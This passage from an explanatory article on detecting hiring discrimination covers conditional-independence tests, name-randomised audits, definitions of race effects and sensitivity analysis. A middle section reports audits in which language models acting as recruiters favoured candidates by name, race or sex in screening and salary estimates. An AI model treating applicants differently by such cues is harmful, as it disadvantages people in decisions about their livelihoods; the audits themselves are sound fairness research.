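The test therefore also rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution that violates conditional independence. This is true for any sample size and any α between 0 and 1, even if all the variables are bounded. At the 5% level, an auditor using the test would detect these violations no more often than by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in twenty.

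*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps explain why, in which the thirtieth decimal place of a score influences two otherwise unrelated variables. In a hiring version, women would be more common among applicants with certain digits in that place, and the employer would favour those digits. Sex and hiring would be independent given the exact score. But among applicants whose scores agree to ten decimal places, they would be associated, just as they would be if the employer discriminated. This explanation would be far-fetched for a real employer, but a test that is valid whenever conditional independence holds has to allow for it, and so can't reject when the same data come from discrimination.

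The theorem does not apply to the employer's two posts. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that when the covariates are discrete, some tests are valid at every sample size and will detect any violation given enough data. Valid and useful tests also exist when the auditor knows the probability of each value of A given the covariates, as in an experiment that assigns names at random. Otherwise the auditor can assume that the distribution of sex and hiring changes smoothly with the score.

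Without these assumptions, the auditor could replace validity at a given sample size with a weaker requirement, that for each distribution the false alarm rate eventually falls to α or below as the sample grows, however long that takes. Sutherland shows that this requirement permits tests with some power against every violation. At any sample size, however, each such test still detects some violations barely more often than α.

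### Tests that practitioners use

Shah and Peters propose the *generalised covariance measure*, which predicts A from X and Y from X, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. If the employer ignores sex, the error in predicting an applicant's sex from their score should not help predict whether they get the job.

This measure is itself an average over the covariates, so cancellation can defeat it. With perfect predictions, the covariance of the errors within a stratum is

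P(A=1 | X=x) × P(A=0 | X=x) × the stratum effect.

For the employer with two posts, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.032 at the easy post and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.032 at the hard one. The average is zero, so the test would miss the discrimination even with unlimited data. He and colleagues construct a continuous example with the same result, in which the correlation between the errors alternates between positive and negative as the covariate changes.

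A more flexible test gives extra weight to pairs of cases with similar covariates, but it is difficult to decide how similar the cases should be. If the range is too wide, opposite effects cancel out, and if it is too narrow, there are too few cases to compare. Choosing the range that makes the dependence look strongest improves power but can also make false alarms more common.

Most of those false alarms come from imperfect predictions. Suppose that the share of women and the hiring rate both jump at a certain score, and that the auditor fits a straight line to each. Both lines will be too low just above the jump and too high just below it, so the errors will be correlated even if the employer ignores sex. In two of He and colleagues' simulations, the test wrongly rejected conditional independence 10% and 21% of the time. Testing more cases makes this worse if the predictions do not improve,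 because the test becomes more likely to detect the auditor's prediction errors. For the generalised covariance measure, Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared prediction errors to shrink faster than 1/n as the number of cases, n, grows.

Grouping the scores into bands makes the covariate discrete, but it also changes the hypothesis. If women tend to have higher scores than men within a band, an employer that looks only at the exact score will hire women at a higher rate in that band.

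### What a non-significant result shows

When a result is not significant, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Suppose a tenth as many people apply to the employer with two posts, and it hires them at the same rates. The estimates are still −20 and +20 points, but the 95% confidence intervals run from −54 to +14 at the easy post and from −9 to +49 at the hard one. Neither effect is significant, and neither is the heterogeneity test (p = 0.08), although the employer's hiring rates have not changed.

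Khademi and colleagues go too far when they take a coefficient that does not differ significantly from zero to imply no discrimination. Even a precise estimate of zero would only rule out a large *average* effect. To show that an effect is negligible, an auditor should decide in advance how large an effect would matter and check that every value in the interval is smaller than that in either direction. With the original 1,000 applicants, the interval for the average effect is −7 to +7 points, which is too wide if a difference of 5 points matters.

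### What an auditor should report

For the employer with two posts, a useful report would give at least these figures.

| Quantity | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at the easy post | −20 | −31 to −9 |
| Effect at the hard post | +20 | +11 to +29 |
| Average effect | 0 | −7 to +7 |
| Effect among women | +12 | +4 to +20 |
| Effect among men | −12 | −21 to −3 |

It would also give the heterogeneity test result (Q = 30.8 with one degree of freedom, p < 0.001), the number of applicants in each stratum, and the number of strata the auditor examined before choosing which to present.

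Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, combined 37 US experiments with 243,202 fictitious applications. Men's callback rate was 0.95 times women's (interval 0.90 to 1.01), which looks like equal treatment overall, but the ratio was 0.47 for nurses (0.33 to 0.67) and 1.58 for engineers (0.84 to 2.97). None of the estimates favouring men in individual occupations was significant, so a list of significant results would have suggested that bias only helps women. The heterogeneity test was significant, though, and the share of women in an occupation predicted the direction of the bias. Averaging over occupations instead of experiments gave a significant ratio of 0.93, so even the overall conclusion depended on the weights.

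A difference in effects between groups needs to be tested directly. Park and Oh found that White women had a significant advantage over White men in female-dominated occupations, but found no significant advantage for Black women over Black men. This does not establish that the advantage differs by race, and they warn that the intervals for Black applicants are wide. Galos and Coppock tested a similar difference directly in their international data. The estimated effect of being a woman rose by 9.1 points from all-male to all-female occupations for minority applicants and by 5.7 points for majority applicants. The difference of 3.4 points had a standard error of 3.4, so it could easily be due to chance.

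## What it means to change someone's race or sex

When researchers vary the sex of fictitious applicants, they change only the name on the application. Interpreting the result as "the effect of being a woman" therefore depends on consistency, which requires Y(1) and Y(0) to describe definite situations. Taking a pill meets this requirement, because the patient either swallows it or does not. But Y(0) for a female applicant could describe the decision she would get if she had been born male, if her application carried a man's name, or if the recruiter mistook her for a man. These changes can have very different effects.

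### No causation without manipulation

In 1986, Holland took the strict position that there is "no causation without manipulation". On his view, a potential outcome makes sense only if the same case could have received the other value of the treatment. An arithmetic programme can be a cause because a school can put the same child on either of two programmes. Nobody can turn a female applicant into a man who is otherwise the same applicant, so he counts her sex as an attribute and not a cause of what happens to her.

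The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) illustrates the problem with *The Sneetches*, a children's book by Dr. Seuss. Sneetches with stars on their bellies enjoy privileges that the others lack, but machines can add and remove the stars, so an observer could see how the same Sneetch fares with and without one. The closest human counterpart is "passing", in which a Black person lives as White or the reverse, but almost all the evidence about it is anecdotal. People's inability to change race prevents the experiment and also keeps the racial hierarchy in place. The National Research Council argues that a society with such machines could not sustain its hierarchy, because members of the disadvantaged group would switch.

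The statistician David Freedman concluded that race cannot have a causal effect because nobody can manipulate it. In 2003, however, Holland recommended studying how race interacts with things that people can change. For example, an employer could remove the names from half its applications and check whether the gap between racial groups is smaller in that half.

### The attribute that a decision-maker perceives

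*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) avoids the objection by taking the perceived attribute as the treatment, as the employer examples so far have done. An employer responds to what it believes about the applicant's sex, and a different name on the application can change that belief. The case that receives the treatment is an employer reading an application.

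The definition must also specify when the treatment occurs. Rahmattalabi and Xiang, who build on this approach, imagine a company whose interviewers give one group unfair scores. If the analyst defines the treatment as the company's perception of an applicant's sex at the final decision, the interview score is already fixed, and comparing applicants with equal scores may show no effect of sex. If the treatment is instead the company's perception when it first reads the résumé, the effect includes the unfair interviews. A later treatment makes unconfoundedness easier to defend, because more of the recorded characteristics come before it, but the analyst cannot detect discrimination at earlier stages.

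This approach suits legal disputes, which usually concern what one employer did. As Rahmattalabi and Xiang explain, a firm that hires on educational achievements with a legitimate connection to the job, and without regard to race, is not liable for discrimination in the schools. The approach is less suited to studying how a lifetime of being treated as a girl affects someone's career. That effect can also be defined using potential outcomes, but the treatment would begin decades before the application, and almost everything on the résumé would be a result of it.

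### Changing one input to a model

A computer model may receive the attribute as a single recorded value. Suppose an employer's model gives each applicant the score

40 + 3 × years of experience + 8 (if the applicant did military service) − 6 (if the sex field says "female"),

and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. A woman with eight years of experience and no military service scores 58, and the employer rejects her. If an auditor changes the sex field to "male" and runs the model again, she scores 64 and gets an interview. The auditor has now observed both Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1 for the same applicant.

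The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference does not arise here. The auditor does not need unconfoundedness either, because each applicant serves as her own comparison. Running every application twice gives the direct effect of the sex field with the other inputs fixed. It also tests the sharp null, which hiring records cannot do, since the auditor can list every applicant whose result changes. (If the model's output is partly random, the auditor has to run each version many times and compare the results.)

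However, the test covers only the sex field, so it would not reveal that the points for military service mostly go to men. If the employer deletes that field and retrains the model, the two runs become identical and the measured effect is zero, even if the new model gives military service more weight than before. The test also doesn't measure how people use the model's output. A recruiter who sees both the score and the applicant's name can still treat women differently.

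### Randomising names

Researchers can test human recruiters by sending many applications and assigning the names at random, since they cannot have a recruiter judge the same application afresh under a second name. In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They usually sent two stronger and two weaker résumés per advertisement, and gave one of each pair a distinctively Black name. They chose first names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were much more common among Black babies but many people did not recognise as Black.

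Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the benefit of eight more years of experience. The gap was 4.1 points among stronger résumés and 2.3 among weaker ones, but this difference of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.6 points if the callbacks were independent.

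Kline and colleagues found a smaller gap in their experiment with 108 large firms, where a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names. Unlike the sex gaps, the race gaps did not cancel out across firms. They varied in size, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, but the data were compatible with no firm favouring Black names. Limiting the false discovery rate to 5%, the researchers identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost.

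Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the difference in callbacks is an effect of the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan specify that it is an effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and many Black Americans don't have a distinctively Black name.

### Language models as recruiters

A language model usually reads a whole résumé with no separate field for sex, but an auditor can give it the same résumé under two names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models this way, all released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White, and was asked whether the candidate should advance to a phone screen, yes or no. The researchers used a setting that removes randomness from the answers.

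GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested on sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train their models to behave well reversed the bias. But one model from 2023 is little evidence of how earlier models behaved in general.

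The average gap understates how often the name mattered. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the gap of 3.01 points, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Together, these figures imply that it accepted only the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 pairs and only the White-named candidate in about 1,460. Each pair compares two particular names, though, so some of these differences may reflect the model's response to those names rather than to race.

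Measured bias also depends on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when they gave models a simple hiring task and an instruction not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Other name audits have found no significant bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who varied only names across hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, and switching between rating and ranking the candidates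 had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

### What else a name signals

An employer can infer social class as well as race from a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find the share of babies with each name whose mothers had finished high school.

| Babies | With the names in the experiment | All in the group |
|---|---|---|
| White girls | 91.7% | 83.9% |
| Black girls | 61.0% | 70.2% |
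| White boys | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Black boys | 66.7% | 68.9% |

Among all girls, the gap between White and Black babies was 13.7 percentage points, but for the girls' names in the experiment, it was 30.7. For boys, the gaps were 14.6 and 25.0. By choosing the most distinctive names, the researchers also chose names that differed more in class than the two populations did.

Suppose an employer ignores sex but hires 30% of the applicants it takes to be middle-class and 20% of those it takes to be working-class. A researcher assigns names to applicants at random, and the employer reads 80% of the women's names and 30% of the men's as working-class. It will then hire 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22% of the applicants with women's names and 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 30% = 27% of those with men's names. This 5-point gap is a real effect of the names, but perceived sex contributed nothing to it. A larger experiment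 would only measure the same gap more precisely.

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the class explanation by checking whether names from better-educated families got more callbacks within each combination of race and sex. In all four groups the correlation was negative, the opposite of what that explanation predicts. This is weak evidence against it, because each group had only nine names and none of the correlations was significant. They also argue that if employers were inferring poverty from Black names, an address in a better neighbourhood should have helped those names more than White ones, but it did not.

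If the employer guesses an applicant's class from their perceived race, the guess is a consequence of perceived race and so part of its effect. If the name suggests class directly, the class signal is a second treatment alongside perceived race. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) points out that researchers cannot tell these two processes apart, because they take place inside the employer's head.

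Other cues carry even more information than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. They acknowledge that a college can also suggest prestige. Their best evidence that race mattered comes from changing the models' internal activity. Using separate examples in which only the demographic details varied, they found the direction in which this activity differed when the person was Black rather than White. They then shifted the activity to the midpoint along that direction while the model read the résumés, and the gap between the colleges shrank considerably. This comes closer to manipulating perceived race itself than changing any name does, although the direction may also encode things the model associates with race,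 including class.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, combined several gender cues and then separated them. They gave five language models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. One version might come from "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional, and the other from "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" one. Each model estimated salaries both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

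In a further test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns but kept the descriptive words the same. The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as an expert. The male-coded words raised it in all eight cases. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Whether the rest of the gap belongs in the effect of sex depends on what the audit is meant to measure. The researchers chose the descriptive words because people often describe men and women differently, but a critic could say that the models are responding to the word "technical" and not to sex.

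### When the cue does not register

A name can also fail to change the perception it is meant to change. If it alters perceived race for only some readers, the average difference in decisions understates the effect of perceived race on those readers. An analyst can correct for this by dividing:

effect among readers whose perception changes = effect of the name on decisions ÷ effect of the name on the share who perceive the applicant as Black.

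For example, if a Black name lowers the callback rate by 1 point and raises the share of readers who perceive the applicant as Black by 20 points, the effect is −5 points among the readers whose perception changed. Leavitt sets out three conditions for this calculation. No reader may perceive the applicant as White when shown the Black name but as Black when shown the White name. The name must affect decisions only through what readers perceive about the applicant. And if a name doesn't change a reader's perception of race, it must not change their other perceptions either. The last condition fails if some readers miss the racial signal in a name but still think it sounds working-class.

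In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three language models for advice about health, salaries and legal problems, and signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. They also asked the models to infer the user's race. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black in 99.3% of cases when the user stated this, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% of cases when the prompt gave a distinctively Black name, depending on the list of names. OLMo 2 never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet this dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. The formula cannot recover an effect of perceived race from that result, because that would require dividing by zero.

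### One version of the treatment, or several?

Khademi and colleagues call the single-version requirement "trivially satisfied" because the protected attribute simulates the treatment. This is true of the model with the sex field, since there is only one way to change "female" to "male". But they apply their method to US income data and to police stops in New York. The income data contain a field for gender, but the salaries came from many employers, who learned each person's sex in different ways and at different times, and changing the field does not make those encounters alike.

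Tonneau and colleagues found that the choice of cue can reverse the direction of the measured bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task they tested, at least two cues for race gave significant results in opposite directions. Cues for gender also did so in eight of the nine. An auditor using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the bias 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender. Different lists of names, by contrast, changed the models' answers in almost identical ways, although few names appeared on more than one list. For these models, different lists of names are therefore close to being a single version of the treatment, while names and dialect are clearly separate versions.

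Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that when there are several versions, an estimate is an average over the versions that occur in the data. Suppose that recruiters learn some applicants' sex from a woman's name and that of others from membership in a women's engineering society. Compared with an otherwise identical application from a man, the name raises the callback rate by 4 percentage points and the membership lowers it by 6. If 70% of the women reveal their sex by name and 30% by membership, the average effect is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = +1 point. If the shares are 40% and 60%, it is −2 points. Two auditors whose data differ in these shares could therefore reach opposite conclusions about recruiters who behave identically.

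The assumption can still hold if the analyst defines A=1 as "a woman whose sex becomes known in one of the ways found in these data, in these proportions". The estimate then has a clear meaning but may not apply to another employer, or to the same employer after it changes its application form. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately.

### Race as a bundle

So far we have treated class, neighbourhood and dialect as obstacles to isolating the effect of race. Some scholars object that these things are part of what race is, so an effect isolated from them is no longer the effect of race. Leavitt describes two responses to this objection.

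Sen and Wasow (2016) compare race to a bundle of sticks, with elements such as name, dialect and neighbourhood. Even if nobody can change a person's race, a researcher can change one element at a time and hold the others fixed. This satisfies Holland's requirement of manipulation, and most experiments on discrimination do something similar. But no such experiment measures the effect of the whole bundle, and the separate effects may not add up to it, because the effect of one element can depend on the others.

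Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects the idea that race can be "an isolated treatment". On this view, being Black in the United States consists partly in having a certain social position, which includes where people are likely to live and how the police are likely to treat them. An experiment that gives its Black and White subjects the same neighbourhood and police record therefore removes part of what it is meant to study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a related criticism of causal diagrams, which show race as a separate point with arrows leading to other features. An arrow means that one thing causes another. If living in a certain kind of neighbourhood is part of what race is, an arrow from race to neighbourhood is a mistake, because race doesn't cause the neighbourhood any more than being a bachelor causes a man to be unmarried.

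Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2025) give the example of two people, one Black and one White, arrested in Brownsville, a poor and mostly Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. Both files list the same location, but the Black person is "expected" there and the White person is "unexpected", so matching files don't give the same information about the two people.

Leavitt finds the same difficulty in a study of hiring in France. Adida, Laitin and Valfort (2010) compared fictitious Muslim and Christian applicants, both of Senegalese origin, and employers responded less favourably to the Muslim. The design separates religion from national origin, but the French debate is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the experiment includes neither group.

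These objections limit what an all-else-equal experiment can be said to measure, but its result still matters. If employers call back Greg but not Jamal when their résumés are identical, Jamal has grounds for complaint whichever theory of race is right. The result would be misinterpreted only if someone took the gap in callbacks to be the whole disadvantage that comes with being Black.

### Leavitt's two effects of race

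Leavitt argues that both responses rest on the mistaken assumption that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. Let ȳ(z, v) be the average decision if every decision-maker read a file with race z and other features v. The difference ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v′) compares two possible decisions by the same people, and is well defined even if v and v′ differ. It requires only that any race can occur with any features. Leavitt thinks this is possible because membership in a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, so a White person arrested in Brownsville is still White, even if unusual there.

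There are therefore many effects of race, which differ in how they weight the other features. Leavitt calls the two extremes the *all-else-equal effect* and the *all-else-within-race effect*, or within-race effect for short:

All-else-equal effect = Σ [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] × r(v)

Within-race effect = Σ ȳ(1, v) × q₁(v) − Σ ȳ(0, v) × q₀(v)

Each sum runs over all values of v. The first effect uses the same weights, r, for both groups, while the second uses separate weights, q₁ and q₀, to weight each group's files by the features typical of that group.

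In the example of the employer with two posts, sex takes the place of race and the post is the only other feature. If the post alone determines the chance of being hired, the all-else-equal effect is zero. The within-sex effect uses the actual shares of women and of men who apply to each post, so it equals the raw gap of −24 points.

A randomised experiment can estimate either effect. To avoid confounding, every decision-maker must have the same chance of receiving each kind of file. If stricter recruiters received more of the women's files, the comparison would mix the effect of the files with differences between recruiters. The women's files may differ from the men's in other ways, as long as the experiment includes every combination of sex and other features that has weight in the chosen effect. Researchers usually make race independent of the other features as well. Leavitt shows that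 this is unnecessary for a valid estimate, and that it instead makes the all-else-equal effect the one the study reports.

### Hispanic voters and Spanish-speaking candidates

Leavitt applied the two definitions to an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024), in which Hispanic adults in the United States listened to a campaign speech. The candidate was introduced as either Josh Martin, who was White, or Josué Martínez, who was Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken in an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. Listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1.

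For the versions with some Spanish, the weights came from real US House candidates who ran advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of White candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mean rating of Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of White candidates with this accent | 96% | 4% |
| Share of Hispanic candidates with this accent | 17% | 83% |
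| Common weight | 48% | 52% |

With the common weights, the effect of the candidate being Hispanic is 0.48 × (0.49 − 0.49) + 0.52 × (0.62 − 0.63), or about −0.01 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.03). With each group's own weights, the average rating is 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62 = 0.60 for the Hispanic candidate and 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63 = 0.50 for the White candidate, so the within-race effect is 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). Hispanic voters prefer a candidate of their own ethnicity under the second definition but not under the first.

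This preference comes entirely from the accent. Listeners rated a native accent 0.13 or 0.14 higher than an American one, whichever candidate was speaking, and most Hispanic candidates who campaign in Spanish have a native accent. The result can be described as a preference for fluent Spanish, if accent is separate from ethnicity, or as a preference for Hispanic candidates as they actually are, if accent is part of being Hispanic. Leavitt accepts that one cannot choose between these descriptions using the data, and that the choice depends on what "Hispanic" means.

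The preference also sometimes persists when other things are equal. When the speech was entirely in English, listeners who perceived the candidate as Hispanic rated him 0.14 higher as a result (0.08 to 0.20), even though the recordings were the same. Leavitt obtained this figure by dividing the effect of the name and label on ratings by their effect on perceived race. The Spanish sentences weakened the effect on perceived race. When they were spoken with a native accent, 35% of listeners perceived the White candidate as Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke only English. When they were spoken with an American accent, 35% perceived the Hispanic candidate as White, compared with 6% when he spoke only English.

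A within-group effect is causal, but it does not show that the decision-maker responded to group membership. The employer with two posts has a within-sex effect of −24 points even if it never looks at an applicant's sex. If a woman claims that the employer would have hired her as a man, her claim depends on the all-else-equal effect, which is zero. Leavitt suggests that studies could report several effects side by side, including mixed ones that hold some features fixed and let others vary with race. A study of this employer would report an effect of 0 when the choice of post is treated as separate from sex, and −24 points when it is treated as part of the comparison.

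## Unmeasured covariates and sensitivity to them

Unconfoundedness must hold for the equal hiring rates at the employer with two posts to show that sex has no effect. It requires that the women and men at each post would have been hired at the same rate if the employer had perceived them all as the same sex. The records contain only sex, post and decision, so they cannot show whether the women had more experience than the men.

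### Can anything confound sex or race?

Unconfoundedness can look easy to satisfy when the treatment is sex or race. In a drug study, doctors may give the drug to sicker patients, so illness affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. But no qualification, job or address that people acquire as adults causes them to be women or to be Black, so it is hard to see what could cause both the attribute and the hiring decision.

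This argument is mostly sound for the effect of a person's sex from birth. A child's sex is nearly random, so girls and boys come from similar families on average. Comparing all the women and men born in a given year therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the total effect of sex on their earnings. But that total includes the effects of schooling, career breaks and every employer they dealt with.

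A complaint against one employer concerns the sex it perceives when it opens an application, and here the argument fails. An applicant's actual sex largely determines what the employer perceives. It can also affect the applicant's experience, for example because more women than men take time out of work to raise children:

perceived sex ← actual sex → experience → decision

Experience is then associated with perceived sex, and actual sex is their common cause. Confounding does not require anything to cause sex.

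Race can share causes with other characteristics even at birth. A child's race depends on the parents' ancestry, and the same family history affects the parents' wealth and where the child grows up. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, give the example of prison sentences, where the data often lack the defendant's family background, housing situation and birthplace. (Anyone who regards such circumstances as part of what race is will not want to remove them from its effect.)

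For a perceived attribute, it is enough to record every input to the decision that differs between the groups within a stratum, rather than everything about the applicants. An auditor may be able to obtain all the inputs to a computer model, but a human recruiter may also respond to an interview, a reference or a colleague's remark. Unconfoundedness can also fail because of how people were selected into the records.

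Some papers on fairness assume unconfoundedness for a treatment other than the sensitive attribute. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) study how to allocate a welfare programme fairly, and assume that access to the programme is unconfounded given the covariates and the sensitive attribute. This assumption allows them to estimate how much the programme benefits women, but not the effect of being a woman.

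### Experience that the records omit

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for the same job, and 75% of the men but 25% of the women are experienced. The employer hires 80% of experienced applicants and 40% of inexperienced ones, regardless of sex.

| Applicants | Women applying | Women hired | Men applying | Men hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 25 | 20 (80%) | 75 | 60 (80%) |
| Inexperienced | 75 | 30 (40%) | 25 | 10 (40%) |
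| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |

An auditor whose records omit experience sees only the last row. It shows a gap of −20 percentage points, although sex affected nobody's decision.

Suppose that another employer lowers women's chances by 20 points at each level of experience, and that the women are the more experienced group.

| Applicants | Women applying | Women hired | Men applying | Men hired |
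|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 75 | 45 (60%) | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Inexperienced | 25 | 5 (20%) | 75 | 30 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The last row now shows equal rates. The employer would have hired 70 of the women if it had perceived them as men, so the auditor cannot detect the discrimination that denied women 20 jobs.

The National Research Council warns that a racial gap in a regression is only descriptive unless the researcher has measured every relevant variable that is correlated with race. It cites Blau and Beller's study of Black and White men's earnings. Among men who had left school 10 to 19 years earlier, education, working hours and other recorded characteristics left 54% of the gap in log earnings unexplained in 1971. The unexplained part, which some people call the "share due to discrimination", also includes the effect of anything the study did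 not record. For instance, the study measured experience as years since leaving school, so it counted years out of work as experience.

### The bias formula

Suppose that a linear regression would give the right answer if it included the unmeasured variable U:

Y = τA + βX + γU + error,

where τ is the effect of A. The auditor has to leave U out. Let δ be the difference in average U between women and men with the same covariates, so that the best linear prediction of U from A and X is δA + ψX. Substituting this for U gives

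Y = (τ + γδ)A + (β + γψ)X + error.

The auditor's estimate is therefore τ + γδ, and the *omitted-variable bias* is γδ. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise it as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". In both examples the impact of experience is 40 points. The imbalance is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 for the first employer and +0.5 for the second, so the estimates are

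First employer: 0 + 40 × (−0.5) = −20

Second employer: −20 + 40 × 0.5 = 0.

Omitting experience would cause no bias if it did not help predict hiring among applicants of the same sex, or if women and men had equal amounts of it. An auditor can sometimes work out the direction of the bias without knowing its size. If a missing characteristic helps applicants and men have more of it, the records make discrimination against women look greater than it is. The biases from several missing characteristics add together, so they may partly cancel.

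A similar equation holds within a stratum even when the regression is not linear:

women's rate − men's rate = effect among women + (women's rate if perceived as men − men's rate).

In the earlier example with better-qualified women at the hard post, this equation becomes 20 − 20 = −10 + (30 − 20). We can compute only the left-hand side from the records.

### Rosenbaum's Γ

A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong unmeasured confounding would have to be to change a conclusion. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 version, which uses a number called Γ (gamma), works best with matched data and for testing the sharp null, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Here, the sharp null is the claim that sex changed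 nobody's decision.

The auditor first pairs each woman with a man who has the same recorded covariates. The first employer has only one post, so any woman can be paired with any man. With random pairing, the auditor can expect 35 pairs in which only the man got the job, 15 in which only the woman did, and 50 in which both or neither did. Suppose these are the actual numbers. The test uses only the 50 pairs with different decisions.

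If the sharp null is true and there is no confounding, the successful applicant in each of these pairs is equally likely to be the man or the woman. The chance that the man is successful in 35 or more of the 50 pairs is then 0.3%, so the auditor would conclude that the employer favours men.

Next, the auditor allows for confounding with a parameter Γ, the largest factor by which two applicants with the same recorded covariates may differ in their odds of being a woman. If Γ = 2, an unmeasured characteristic could double one applicant's odds relative to the other's. The chance that the successful member of a pair is the man could then range from 1/3 to 2/3, and in general from 1/(1+Γ) to Γ/(1+Γ). *Re-Evaluating Strengthened-IV Designs* (2019) explains that the worst case is a characteristic that always belongs to the member of the pair with the better outcome.

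For yes-or-no decisions, *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (2026) gives the resulting bound on the p-value as a binomial probability. In this example, the bound is the chance of at least 35 successes in 50 trials when each succeeds with probability Γ/(1+Γ).

| Γ | Highest chance that the successful applicant is the man | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.003 |
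| 1.2 | 55% | 0.019 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.096 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.37 |

Finally, the auditor reports the largest Γ at which the worst-case p-value stays below 5%, which is about 1.36. Experience is a much stronger confounder than that, because the odds of being a woman are 25 to 75 for an experienced applicant and 75 to 25 for an inexperienced one, a difference of a factor of 9. A smaller Γ would be enough for a characteristic that always accompanied success, but some experienced applicants fail and some inexperienced ones succeed.

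### Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value

Γ limits the confounder's association with sex and assumes the worst about its association with hiring. Cinelli and Hazlett's method specifies both, each as a share of variance:

- R²_A is the share of the variation in A, after accounting for X, that the confounder explains.
- R²_Y is the share of the variation in Y, after accounting for X and A, that it explains.

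The size of the bias is then

√(R²_Y × R²_A / (1 − R²_A)) × s,

where s is the standard deviation of Y left over after accounting for A and X, divided by that of A left over after accounting for X. The auditor can calculate s from the records. For the first employer it is 0.48/0.5 = 0.96. Experience explains 25% of the variation in sex and 13% of the remaining variation in hiring, so the formula gives √(0.13 × 0.25/0.75) × 0.96 = 0.20, the whole 20-point gap.

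An auditor who lacks experience data cannot calculate those two shares. The *robustness value* (RV) instead gives the strength that a confounder would need, if the two shares were equal, to reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |estimate| / s.

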